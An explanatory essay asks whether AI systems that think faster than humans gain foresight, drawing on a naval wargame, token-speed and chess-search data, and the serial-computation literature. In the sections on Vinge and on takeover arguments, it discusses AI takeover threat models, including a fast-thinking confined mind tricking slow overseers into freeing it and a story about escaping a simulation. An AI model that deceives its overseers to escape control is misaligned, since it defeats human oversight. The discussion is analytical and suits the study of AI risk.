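# Can an AI turn faster thinking into greater foresight?

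## The claim that a faster thinker can also see further ahead

Writers on the risks of advanced AI often argue that a machine that thinks much faster than people could also plan further ahead. The claim conflicts with a familiar rule of competition, that a commander, a firm or a chess player under time pressure must think less in order to move faster.

In a hypothetical wargame between two fleets, both sides issue orders once an hour. Human officers command one fleet, and an AI that thinks 100 times faster commands the other. For the first ten minutes of each hour, neither side has anything useful to think about because the reports on what the last orders achieved have not arrived. Both sides then have fifty minutes to settle the next move. In that time the AI does as much thinking as a human would in about 83 hours, but its orders still go out at the same moment as the officers' orders.

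### The thinking budget

Serial thinking, in which each step needs the result of the one before, matters most here. Working out a line of play is largely serial, because the right third move depends on the enemy's answer to the second, which depends on what the second move was. Extra officers can examine other lines through parallel thinking (reasoning split among copies or processors that work at the same time), but only faster steps can shorten the time it takes to work out a single line. The speed ratio, written *s*, is how many times faster than a human a system does the same serial thinking. For the AI in the wargame, *s* = 100, and for the officers it is 1.

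The decision interval, *T*, is the time between one move and the next. It is wall-clock time: time as it passes in the world, the same for all sides. Some of it is no use for thinking. The waiting time, *w*, is the part of the interval in which useful thinking must wait for an observation, an action's effect or an opponent's reply. That leaves *T* − *w* for deliberation, and in every minute of it the system does *s* minutes' worth of human thinking. Its thinking budget per move, *d*, is therefore

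*d* = *s*(*T* − *w*)

The answer is given in subjective time, which is the time a human would need to do the same thinking. The term implies nothing about whether the machine experiences anything.

With *T* at 60 minutes and *w* at 10, the officers have 1 × 50 = 50 minutes to think. The AI has 100 × 50 = 5,000 minutes, or 83 hours and 20 minutes, a little over two working weeks for every order it sends. As long as both sides wait equally long, the AI always has 100 times as much thinking time as the officers, but both amounts shrink as the wait grows. If the reports took 55 minutes to arrive, the officers would have five minutes and the AI a little over eight hours. If they took the full hour, neither side would have any time to think, however fast the AI's processor was.

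The formula also shows why a thinker whose thinking speed is fixed has to respond more slowly to gain foresight. Suppose the officers want five hours to think instead of fifty minutes. Their *s* is fixed at 1 and the reports still take ten minutes, so *T* has to grow to five hours and ten minutes. By then the enemy has moved five times. The officers' plan would be out of date, and despite the extra care, it might be worth less than a hasty plan based on fresh reports.

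The AI can match the officers' fifty minutes of thought in thirty seconds. If the rules let it move whenever it liked, and reports still arrived after ten minutes, it could give orders every ten and a half minutes with as much thought behind each as the officers put into theirs. It could also keep to the hourly rhythm and think for the equivalent of 83 hours before each move, or move every twenty minutes, three times as often as the officers, with 16 hours and 40 minutes of thought behind each move. The AI still has to trade thought for speed, since moving every twenty minutes instead of every hour cuts its thinking per move by four-fifths. But over a wide range of choices, it can both move more often than the officers and put more thought into each move.

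Foresight here means the ability to predict the consequences of one's options far enough ahead, and accurately enough, to choose better. More time to think doesn't guarantee it. If the AI spends 83 hours on a detailed forecast and then issues the same order it would have issued after one hour, the other 82 hours added no foresight. The formula measures how much thinking time the AI has, but most of the disagreement is about how much foresight that time produces.

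### Where the idea comes from

The argument predates any machine it could apply to. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence. He called the resulting break in history "the Singularity" and based much of his case on simulation. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because the trials have to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran the same sort of simulation at much higher speeds would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals. This amounts to claiming that speed becomes foresight, because the machines would be faster at trying out options before anyone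 acts.

The essay also contains a thought experiment about confinement. Imagine being locked in your house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times slower than you. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your own time you would hit on "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. At that ratio one of your years takes about 32 seconds on the masters' clock, so they would have a few minutes in which to notice anything. Vinge named this fast-thinking kind of mind "weak superhumanity", and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. (Three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner, so the guess is not a harsh one.)

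Vinge's reason for calling this kind of superhuman mind "weak" is still among the best objections to the claim that a faster thinker can see further ahead. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold speed-up, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours. It would have the same speed advantage as the prisoner and as much time to think, but presumably it still wouldn't work out how to escape.

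The natural reply is that speed helps only a thinker whose extra steps improve its answer. The prisoner can use another year to come up with a plan, find the flaw in it and try a different one, while the dog's extra steps mostly repeat earlier ones. Vinge came close to this in a parenthesis, allowing that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might be something different. *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay, omits the parenthesis.

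Whether extra speed helps also depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, suggests picturing a separate curve for each task, showing how performance rises with speed or some other kind of intelligence. A clever human's curve for noughts and crosses goes flat within minutes, and 83 hours would be wasted on the game because a player who has worked it out has nothing left to find. The same person's curve for planning a naval campaign may still be climbing after a month. A mind can therefore benefit from extra speed at one task, like Vinge's prisoner, but not at another, like Vinge's dog, and a large speed ratio does not show which case applies.

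The reading group was working through *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry by Pablo that cites the book, defines it as a mind that can do what an ordinary person's mind can do, only far faster. By this definition the machine has no deeper insight than a person, which puts it close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. Bostrom treated two other forms separately: collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't. The dog objection amounts to saying that the speed form can't be relied on to produce the quality form. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thought each form could eventually lead to the others, because a fast enough mind could set about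 building a better one.

Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds*, a post by the blogger Milan, quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. When a friend drops a teacup, the 10,000-fold mind watches it drift towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. "Several hours" is a bit too long, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is an hour and a quarter at that speed. The example is still useful because it shows a limit that the passage doesn't dwell on. The fast mind foresees the crash and orders a new cup, but it can't catch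 the old one unless it has a hand that moves as fast as its thoughts.

Bostrom expected such speeds because computer hardware is much faster than neurons. In the extract that makes up AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he puts the peak rate of a biological neuron at about 200 cycles a second and that of a modern microprocessor at about two billion, which is ten million times faster. Because neurons are so slow, a brain can't fit much more than a hundred sequential steps into anything it does in under a second. Brains therefore rely on doing many things at once, and they are poor at the long chains of dependent steps that many important algorithms require.

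In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) argues that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources, because it gains more than a month every year. That is plausible for work that accumulates, like research, but less convincing for foresight on a single move. In the fleet game, a 10% advantage means 55 minutes of thought against 50, and the two commanders would have to be very evenly matched for the extra five minutes to affect the result.

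### How arguments about AI takeover use it

People who argue that AI could take control from humanity must explain how it would win against opponents who begin with nearly all the power. Speed is one of the simplest explanations. It requires no mysterious new kind of intelligence, and it gives the AI time to anticipate what people will do and prepare a response before they act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate how fast digital minds could think in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike, digital minds could still think 10,000 times faster than people. In the fleet game, that would allow 347 days of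 thought per order. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as a point about what physics permits, and it doesn't measure how fast actual AI systems think. They add that an AI strongly superior on only one or two dimensions might gain a decisive advantage, and cite the Spanish conquistadors as a case where fairly small differences between groups produced dominance.

Some people who explain AI risk to newcomers make the same point without arithmetic. They first play a video of a crowd on a station platform, slowed down until everyone looks motionless. Then they ask the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions ten million times faster than people for a year, which is ten million years of subjective time. To such systems, humans would look like plants or rocks. The video is supposed to be slowed down about 100 times, but judging by the reported frame rates (1,300 a second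 for filming and 50 for playback), the true figure is nearer 26. If anything, this helps the argument, because it means a smaller slowdown is enough to make people look motionless.

The video shows how little people can do while the machine thinks, but not how little the machine may be able to do in the meantime if it has to wait for drones to fly and human helpers to answer the phone. Another popular illustration, Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, which *that alien message the animation* adapts, has a different limitation. In the story, humanity discovers that it lives inside a simulation run by aliens. Over millions of subjective years, people study the aliens' signals and technology, get the aliens' own systems to produce self-replicating machines, and escape. The situation is like Vinge's locked house, but with a whole civilisation inside. However, the aliens are less intelligent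 than the humans as well as slower, so the story can't show how much speed alone would have achieved.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that faster thinking doesn't speed up results by the same factor. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour of shopping remains, so the whole trip becomes only two and a half times faster. A civilisation of very fast minds would also have to wait for experiments to finish. They answer that a good thinker can reduce the waiting by getting more out of existing data, running many quick tests in place of a slow one, or building something that will work whatever the test would have shown. In the formula, they treat *w* as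 partly under the thinker's control. How much control the thinker has over it may be their largest disagreement with their critics.

An opponent that forces the pace can sharply reduce the officers' foresight without improving its own. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI-driven change could force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. In effect, *T* would shrink while people's *s* stayed at 1. If both fleets had to move every fifteen minutes, and reports still took ten, the officers would have five minutes to think instead of fifty, while the AI would have the equivalent of more than eight hours.

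The value of the AI's 83 hours still depends on three things that the formula leaves open. The first is how much better a decision becomes when the thinking behind it grows a hundredfold, and where the improvement stops. The second is what a side loses by pausing to think while events continue. The third is what no amount of thinking can supply, because the information is in the enemy's head, or doesn't exist yet, or because, according to the critics cited in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the world is too complex for anyone to predict very far ahead.

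## How fast AI systems think, and why more copies are not the same as speed

In the fleet game, the AI had an assigned speed ratio of 100. For a real system, we have to measure the ratio, and the two obvious methods give different answers. AI companies can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. This may look like speed from outside, but it helps much less than faster thinking does with a long chain of reasoning.

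### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which needs the output of the one below. The new token is added to the text, and the whole stack runs again. Models that reason before answering generate their reasoning the same way, as a long series of intermediate steps called a chain of thought. The model can't choose the 500th token of that chain until it has the 499 before it, so its reasoning is serial.

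How long each token takes depends largely on moving data. Cerebras (2026), a maker of rival hardware, explains that ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) keep the numbers that make up the model in separate memory chips and have to move them to the processor again for every token. Splitting the model across more GPUs can let an operator serve more people at once, but the chips then have to wait for each other at the end of every layer, and beyond some number of chips a single answer takes longer. Cerebras avoids much of this by using an entire silicon wafer as one chip, which keeps the model's numbers beside the processor cores. Each wafer handles some of the layers and passes its result to the next wafer.

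OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that this hardware would run GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most capable model at the time, at up to 750 tokens per second. That is up to 14 times the speed of its Standard service, so Standard runs at about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation describes a tier in between, at up to 2.5 times Standard. Ultrafast has since been run on GPUs too. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports up to eight times the Standard speed for a newer model on Nvidia's chips, but gives no figure in tokens per second. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that by mid-November OpenAI was offering subscribers on its $500 plan Ultrafast access to its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

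Some openly available models run faster still. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, 23 times the median provider's speed. Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens per second for its next machine, the CS-4, on the smaller GPT-OSS-120B. Nakamura (2026) repeats that figure in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, but is somewhat sceptical about what it will do for users. The highest figure comes from the startup Taalas, whose custom chip runs a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 17,000 tokens per second, as Willison (2026) reported in February. But that model is small and dates from July 2024, so it would be rather poor at a task like naval command despite its speed.

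### Two ways to estimate the speed ratio

The easy method compares how fast a model produces tokens with how fast people talk. People talk at roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word by a common rule of thumb. At 750 tokens per second, a model writes about 560 words per second, 225 times as fast as speech. At the Standard speed, the ratio is about 16. On this measure, the faster speed already exceeds the wargame's *s* of 100.

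However, a token isn't a fixed amount of thought. People do much of their thinking without words, while a model may use hundreds of tokens on a step that a person would do at a glance. The amount of thought per token also varies between models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same plan, it finishes the plan twice as fast, even if it generates the same number of tokens per second.

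The better method is to divide the time a person needs to do a task to a given standard by the time the machine needs to reach the same standard. This picks up improvements that the token count misses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in latency simulations, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

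Fast hardware also shows a smaller gain when speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task. When Cerebras gave both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol the same professional tasks from a benchmark called GDP-Val, the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times faster, although it can write tokens up to 14 times faster. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports a similar difference in a comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ultrafast writes tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5, but it completed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, only seven times as fast at comparable accuracy (11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes). Cerebras ran these tests and sells the hardware, so it had no reason to understate the gains.

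The gain probably fell short of 14-fold mostly because some of the time went on things other than writing tokens, such as running programs and waiting for tools to respond. If the full factor of 14 applied throughout the GDP-Val tasks, a 5.6-fold gain means that about 12% of the original time went on such things. Even an infinitely fast model would then be less than nine times faster on these tasks. Nakamura describes a case where this share was larger. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used an AI to track down a driver bug, and reaching the one-line fix took 24 debugging patches and 18 restarts. A faster model would have written the patches sooner, but it would not have shortened the restarts.

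Suppose an expert takes seven hours to finish a report that the Standard model finishes equally well in one. The model is then 7 times as fast as the expert at that job. If the GDP-Val result carries over, Ultrafast would be about 39 times as fast as the expert. That is lower than the 98 times estimated from token speeds and the 225 times from the comparison with speech.

The ratio also varies enormously between tasks. In the comments on a blog post about processor speeds, one writer estimated that a language model at 50 tokens per second wrote about 20 times as fast as a quick typist, whereas computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Another example from the same discussion is a 1997 chess program on a home computer, which needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to match them. Its ratio at equal quality of play was therefore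 below 1, even though it examined positions far faster than any grandmaster. If a system can't do a task at all, as with Vinge's dog, it has no speed ratio for that task.

### Clock speeds and the ceiling

Both methods give figures far below the ten million that Bostrom reached by comparing processors with neurons. The researcher Ege Erdil explains why in the post that started that discussion, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful operation finishes in one tick. Fetching data from the nearest store on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. A language model mainly multiplies matrices, and each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on the Nvidia chip that Erdil examined, or around 100 microseconds if the matrices are large enough to keep the chip busy. A model with 100 layers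 has to do at least 200 of these multiplications in sequence for each token. At 100 microseconds each, that takes 20 milliseconds, or about 20 million clock ticks, so the model produces 50 tokens per second.

Erdil went further and denied that the models of the time thought faster than people in any meaningful sense. By one estimate, the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. This part of the argument is weaker, given Erdil's own distinction between sequential and parallel work. The brain spreads its arithmetic over billions of slow neurons, so the estimate describes how much it does in parallel, not how quickly it gets from one step to the next.

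Hardware has since exceeded the figure of 50. Ultrafast produces 750 tokens per second, or one every 1.3 milliseconds. The Taalas chip takes about 59 microseconds per token, less than Erdil allowed for a single efficient multiplication. The main objection still holds, because a clock running at a billion ticks per second completes more than a million ticks for every token Ultrafast produces. Clock speed can help estimate what future hardware might allow, but it doesn't give the speed ratio of any existing system.

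In a 2025 demonstration, a mid-sized model wrote a program in 1.5 seconds. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, guesses that the same job could take about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster. Gwern lists ten ways to reduce delay, including more compact programming languages, terser chains of thought, chips with one model's numbers permanently wired in, and computing with light. Taalas has since tried the hard-wired chip, as described above. But the 150-fold speedup is still a guess, and it assumes that the gains from different methods can be combined. Several of the methods also shrink or simplify the model, and a smaller model may plan worse.

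Physics also sets a distant limit on speed. A hardware engineer who replied to Erdil thought that dedicated circuits could run a model about a million times faster than a brain, using about 310,000 times as much silicon as one high-end GPU. Erdil answered that a chip with enough multipliers for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to cross one kilometre, so such a chip couldn't run on a single clock faster than about 300,000 ticks per second. The engineer would use thousands of small chips with optical links, but signals would still have to travel between them.

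### Problems that more copies cannot shorten

Buying more GPUs is much easier than building a faster one, so the cheapest way to add thinking is to run more copies of an AI system. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that this isn't enough for many important problems, where progress requires more steps in sequence. They use Sudoku as an everyday example. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square depends on the others, so extra people would mostly have to wait.

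The formal version uses a standard idea from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem of size *N* counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a reasonable number of components (a polynomial in *N*) and very few layers (a power of the logarithm of *N*). For an input a million symbols long, the logarithm is about 20, so the circuit might have 20 or 400 layers, far fewer than a million. Liu and colleagues call every other problem inherently serial. A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, so it counts as parallel. Writing out a chain of thought lets the model take more steps on a longer problem.

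Their simplest example is the cellular automaton, a row of cells updated by a fixed rule, where each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. The rule for one of these automata, Rule 110, has just eight cases, yet mathematicians have proved that it can carry out any computation. A general shortcut to row one million would therefore be a shortcut for everything a computer does. The same is true of many-body physics. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an imaginary computer made of billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other, so anyone who could always predict the balls without following each collision could also skip ahead in any program. The example closest to the wargame is sequential decisions, where each choice changes the situation for the next. Liu and colleagues construct such problems and prove that even an approximately optimal policy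 for them is inherently serial.

All of this depends on an unproven assumption that nearly every complexity theorist believes: some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time have no fast parallel solution. The results about Rule 110 and the specially constructed decision problems follow given that assumption, but the claim that real planning or mathematical reasoning is inherently serial is a hypothesis. For school mathematics, the paper's case rests on a resemblance between word problems and a kind of circuit that theorists class as serial.

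The theory also covers only the general case. Particular problems may have shortcuts. For example, astronomers can calculate where a lone planet will be in a thousand years without stepping through the years between. An approximate answer computed in parallel may also be good enough, since a commander rarely needs an exact forecast. In principle, copies can even replace steps if each copy guesses a complete sequence of events and checks whether it is consistent. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible outcomes at each of thirty steps, there are about a billion sequences to check.

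Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, gives the limit for a job that is partly serial. If a fraction *p* of the work can be shared among *n* copies, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose one copy of the AI takes fifty minutes to plan a move. It spends ten minutes working out a main line of play, where each step depends on the last, and forty checking independent enemy replies. Only the checking can be divided among copies, so *p* is 0.8. Four copies finish in 20 minutes, forty in 11 minutes, and four hundred in 10 minutes and 6 seconds. Adding copies can never cut the time below ten minutes, so the speedup is at most fivefold, whereas a single copy on hardware ten times faster finishes in five minutes. The four hundred copies could instead use the full fifty minutes to check four hundred times as many enemy replies. That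 would make the AI much harder to surprise, but it wouldn't extend the main line by even one move.

Experiments with language models suggest the same. Liu and colleagues cite measurements on four sets of competition mathematics problems, in which one long chain of thought beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy levelled off as more votes were added but kept rising as chains got longer. However, shorter chains can run side by side, so sixteen chains of 1,000 tokens can finish in a sixteenth of the time that one chain of 16,000 needs. Once a system is running at its top speed, adding copies may be the only way to do more thinking before a deadline.

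### What longer reasoning does for current models

Higher token speed lets a model write a longer chain before the deadline. This helps only if the extra length improves the answer, which it generally does up to a point. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with chain length, peaks, and then declines. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured the decline in six models by asking for an answer repeatedly at successive points in each chain. It classed between 41% and 74% of the thinking as redundant. Late steps mostly changed nothing, and accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. The true drop may be smaller, because the peak of a noisy curve tends to look higher than it is.

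Part of the well-known decline in accuracy as reasoning chains get longer may be a selection effect. The chains still running after about 2,000 tokens are not a fair sample of all the chains, according to *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (November 2026). Similarly, in an exam that people may leave when they finish, those still writing at the end will probably get lower marks than those who left early, but not because of the extra time. In two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished chains did fall with length. Yet the chains that were still reasoning improved, by 8.5 and 20 percentage points, and four other models showed the same pattern.

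The same caution applies to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on questions about what other people know and believe, a skill a planner would need against a human enemy. Errors clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the hardest benchmark, and the paper attributes them to the long reasoning itself. But hard questions tend to produce both long responses and wrong ones, so the clustering alone can't show that length caused the errors.

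On some tasks, more thinking does seem to make models less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) studied test-time compute, the computation a trained system spends on a given problem. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. But on some of the five main tasks the researchers built to bring out failures, several models got worse the longer they reasoned. The researchers counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Older tasks known for tripping up larger models showed little of this effect, so longer reasoning seems to cause a different kind of failure. *Conserved Verdicts* drew its evidence from mathematics and olympiad problems, so it doesn't settle what happens on tasks like these.

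Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that small errors add up. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being entirely right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the problem to the model's limited capacity to attend to everything it has already written. It also cites a study of hard problems in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often, because the models dropped ideas too early. Such a model could use up a very large thinking budget without following any plan to its end.

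Training can change whether longer reasoning helps. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that when a model learns from short stretches of worked reasoning, more of this training can at first increase its errors over long chains, before its reasoning eventually becomes stable. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studies models that answer questions about sound. Without the paper's training method, performance collapsed as reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to 76.5%. A version that also penalised unnecessary reasoning reached 77.1% with a chain of only 35 to 40 tokens.

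These experiments cover very little of the time a fast model would have in the wargame. *Conserved Verdicts* limited its longest chains to 16,384 tokens, which Ultrafast would write in 22 seconds. In fifty minutes it could write 2.25 million tokens, about 137 times as many.

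## What extra thinking time buys in games with known rules

Researchers can measure how much extra thinking time helps a program play a board game. They give one copy of the program one minute per move and another copy two minutes, have them play a thousand games against each other, and count the wins. Researchers can't repeat a naval campaign a thousand times, so the most careful measurements of the effect of thinking time come from games, mainly chess.

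### How a program looks ahead

Suppose a chess program is considering only two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The program generates the four resulting positions, and a scoring rule called an evaluation function estimates how good each one is for the program, measured in pawns. The positions after A score +5 and −3, and those after B score +1 and +2. The program then gives each move the lower of its two scores, because the opponent would choose that reply. A is therefore worth −3 and B is worth +1, so the program plays B, even though A could have led to the best of the four positions.

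That search looked two plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side). With time for a third ply, the program might find that the reply that had counted against A lets you win the enemy queen and reach +6. If the other scores stay the same, A is now worth +5, and the program plays A instead. The extra thinking counts as foresight because it led to a better move.

Each extra ply multiplies the work. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves in every position, where looking four plies ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million. Good programs avoid most of this work. If a program has already scored move B at +1 for you, and the first reply it examines to move A leaves you at −3, it can drop A, because your opponent's other replies can't make A better for you. This shortcut,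 called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, also uses riskier methods, such as following promising lines further and cutting unpromising ones short.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, searches differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network gives every legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth trying, and rates the position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

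The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs in rounds. In each round, the program starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring moves that the network rated likely, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program averages the value into the score of every move that led there. After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often. In the example above, the first few rounds might go to A. Once one of them reached the −3 reply, A's average would fall and the search would turn to B. It would find the attack on the queen only if it came back to A often enough. The tree therefore grows deep along a few lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

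AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish examined 70 million. With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. The match shows that a program can examine nearly 900 times fewer positions and still choose better moves, provided it examines the right ones. The two programs ran on very different hardware, so the match doesn't show which method is better for the money.

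### How much further a faster program can see

The number of plies that a speed-up adds depends on the effective branching factor, *b*: how many times the work grows with each extra ply, after all the shortcuts. Searching *D* plies deep takes about *b*<sup>*D*</sup> positions. A machine *s* times faster gets through *s* × *b*<sup>*D*</sup> positions in the same time, so it reaches a new depth *D*′ where *b*<sup>*D*′</sup> = *s* × *b*<sup>*D*</sup>. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

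*D*′ − *D* = ln *s* / ln *b*

A thousandfold speed-up adds about four plies, or two moves by each side, at *b* = 6 and about ten plies at *b* = 2. For the AI in the fleet game, with *s* = 100, the gain would be 2.6 plies at *b* = 6 and 6.6 at *b* = 2. Because depth grows with the logarithm of speed, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed adds the same depth as going from 1 to 10 times.

Good judgement lowers *b*, which makes speed more valuable. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) measured how widely AlphaZero's network spreads its first guesses over the opening 20 plies of chess. The spread was equivalent to about 2.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> equally likely openings, compared with 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> for a player who picks legal moves at random. That is roughly 4 candidate moves per ply instead of 26. With a thousandfold speed-up, a searcher that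 had to consider all 26 moves would look only about two plies further ahead, while one that could safely consider just 4 would gain nearly five. Vinge's fast dog is like the first searcher because it has plenty of time but can't tell which lines are worth searching.

In practice, modern engines have a very low branching factor. *Useful data*, a page of test results on the Stockfish project's wiki, lists how many positions each version examined to reach each depth from the starting position. For Stockfish 18, the average branching factor is about 1.7 at depth 30 and 1.5 at depth 50. Because *b* falls as the search gets deeper, going from depth 30 to depth 50 took only 62 times as many positions. With *b* fixed at 1.5, the formula would predict ten extra plies for that much work, not twenty. At depth 50, the engine has followed a few lines for 50 plies or more but stopped searching most of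 the others much earlier, so it hasn't necessarily foreseen the next 50 plies.

The test page also shows that the engine plays worse when it has to look more widely. In games of about a minute per side, Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 rating points when it had to work out its two best moves in full instead of one, and 235 points when it had to work out five. A commander who asks the staff for five fully developed plans similarly leaves them less time to work on the best one.

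### What a doubling of speed is worth

Plies are a means to winning, so the more useful measure is Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players gives their expected score against each other. If one player is rated Δ points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−Δ/400</sup>)

Equal players score 50% each. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

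Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each program used. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or roughly 73 and 74 points per doubling. A player with a 73-point lead has an expected score of 60%. At the same rate, a tenfold advantage in computing power gives 80%, and the hundredfold advantage in the fleet game gives 94%. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on a similar rate of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed.

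However, these figures compare different programs over six decades, and the later programs had better software as well as faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. That figure is hard to trust because hardware and software improved together throughout the period, so a regression can attribute the effects of one to the other. They themselves cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 home computer.

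Controlled tests avoid this problem by giving the same engine more time. The Chess Programming Wiki reports one for Komodo 9.3, and *Useful data* has several for Stockfish. The times below are for each side's whole game and exclude a small amount added per move.

| Engine | Less time | More time | Gain in Elo | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 9.3 | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 144 | 144 |
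| Komodo 9.3 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 133 | 133 |
| Komodo 9.3 | 40 seconds | 80 seconds | 112 | 112 |
| Stockfish | 10 seconds | 80 seconds | about 393 | 131 |
| Stockfish | 60 seconds | 480 seconds | 218 | 73 |

(The fourth row adds the results of two matches, because the testers did not play that pairing.)

The last row gives the same 73 points per doubling as the historical comparison, but this looks like a coincidence. The same engine gained almost twice as much per doubling when it started from ten seconds, so no single figure describes the gain in chess. The Stockfish tests are also old. According to the forum thread *SMP SF Formula*, the test of an eightfold increase from 60 seconds dates from before the engine adopted a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020.

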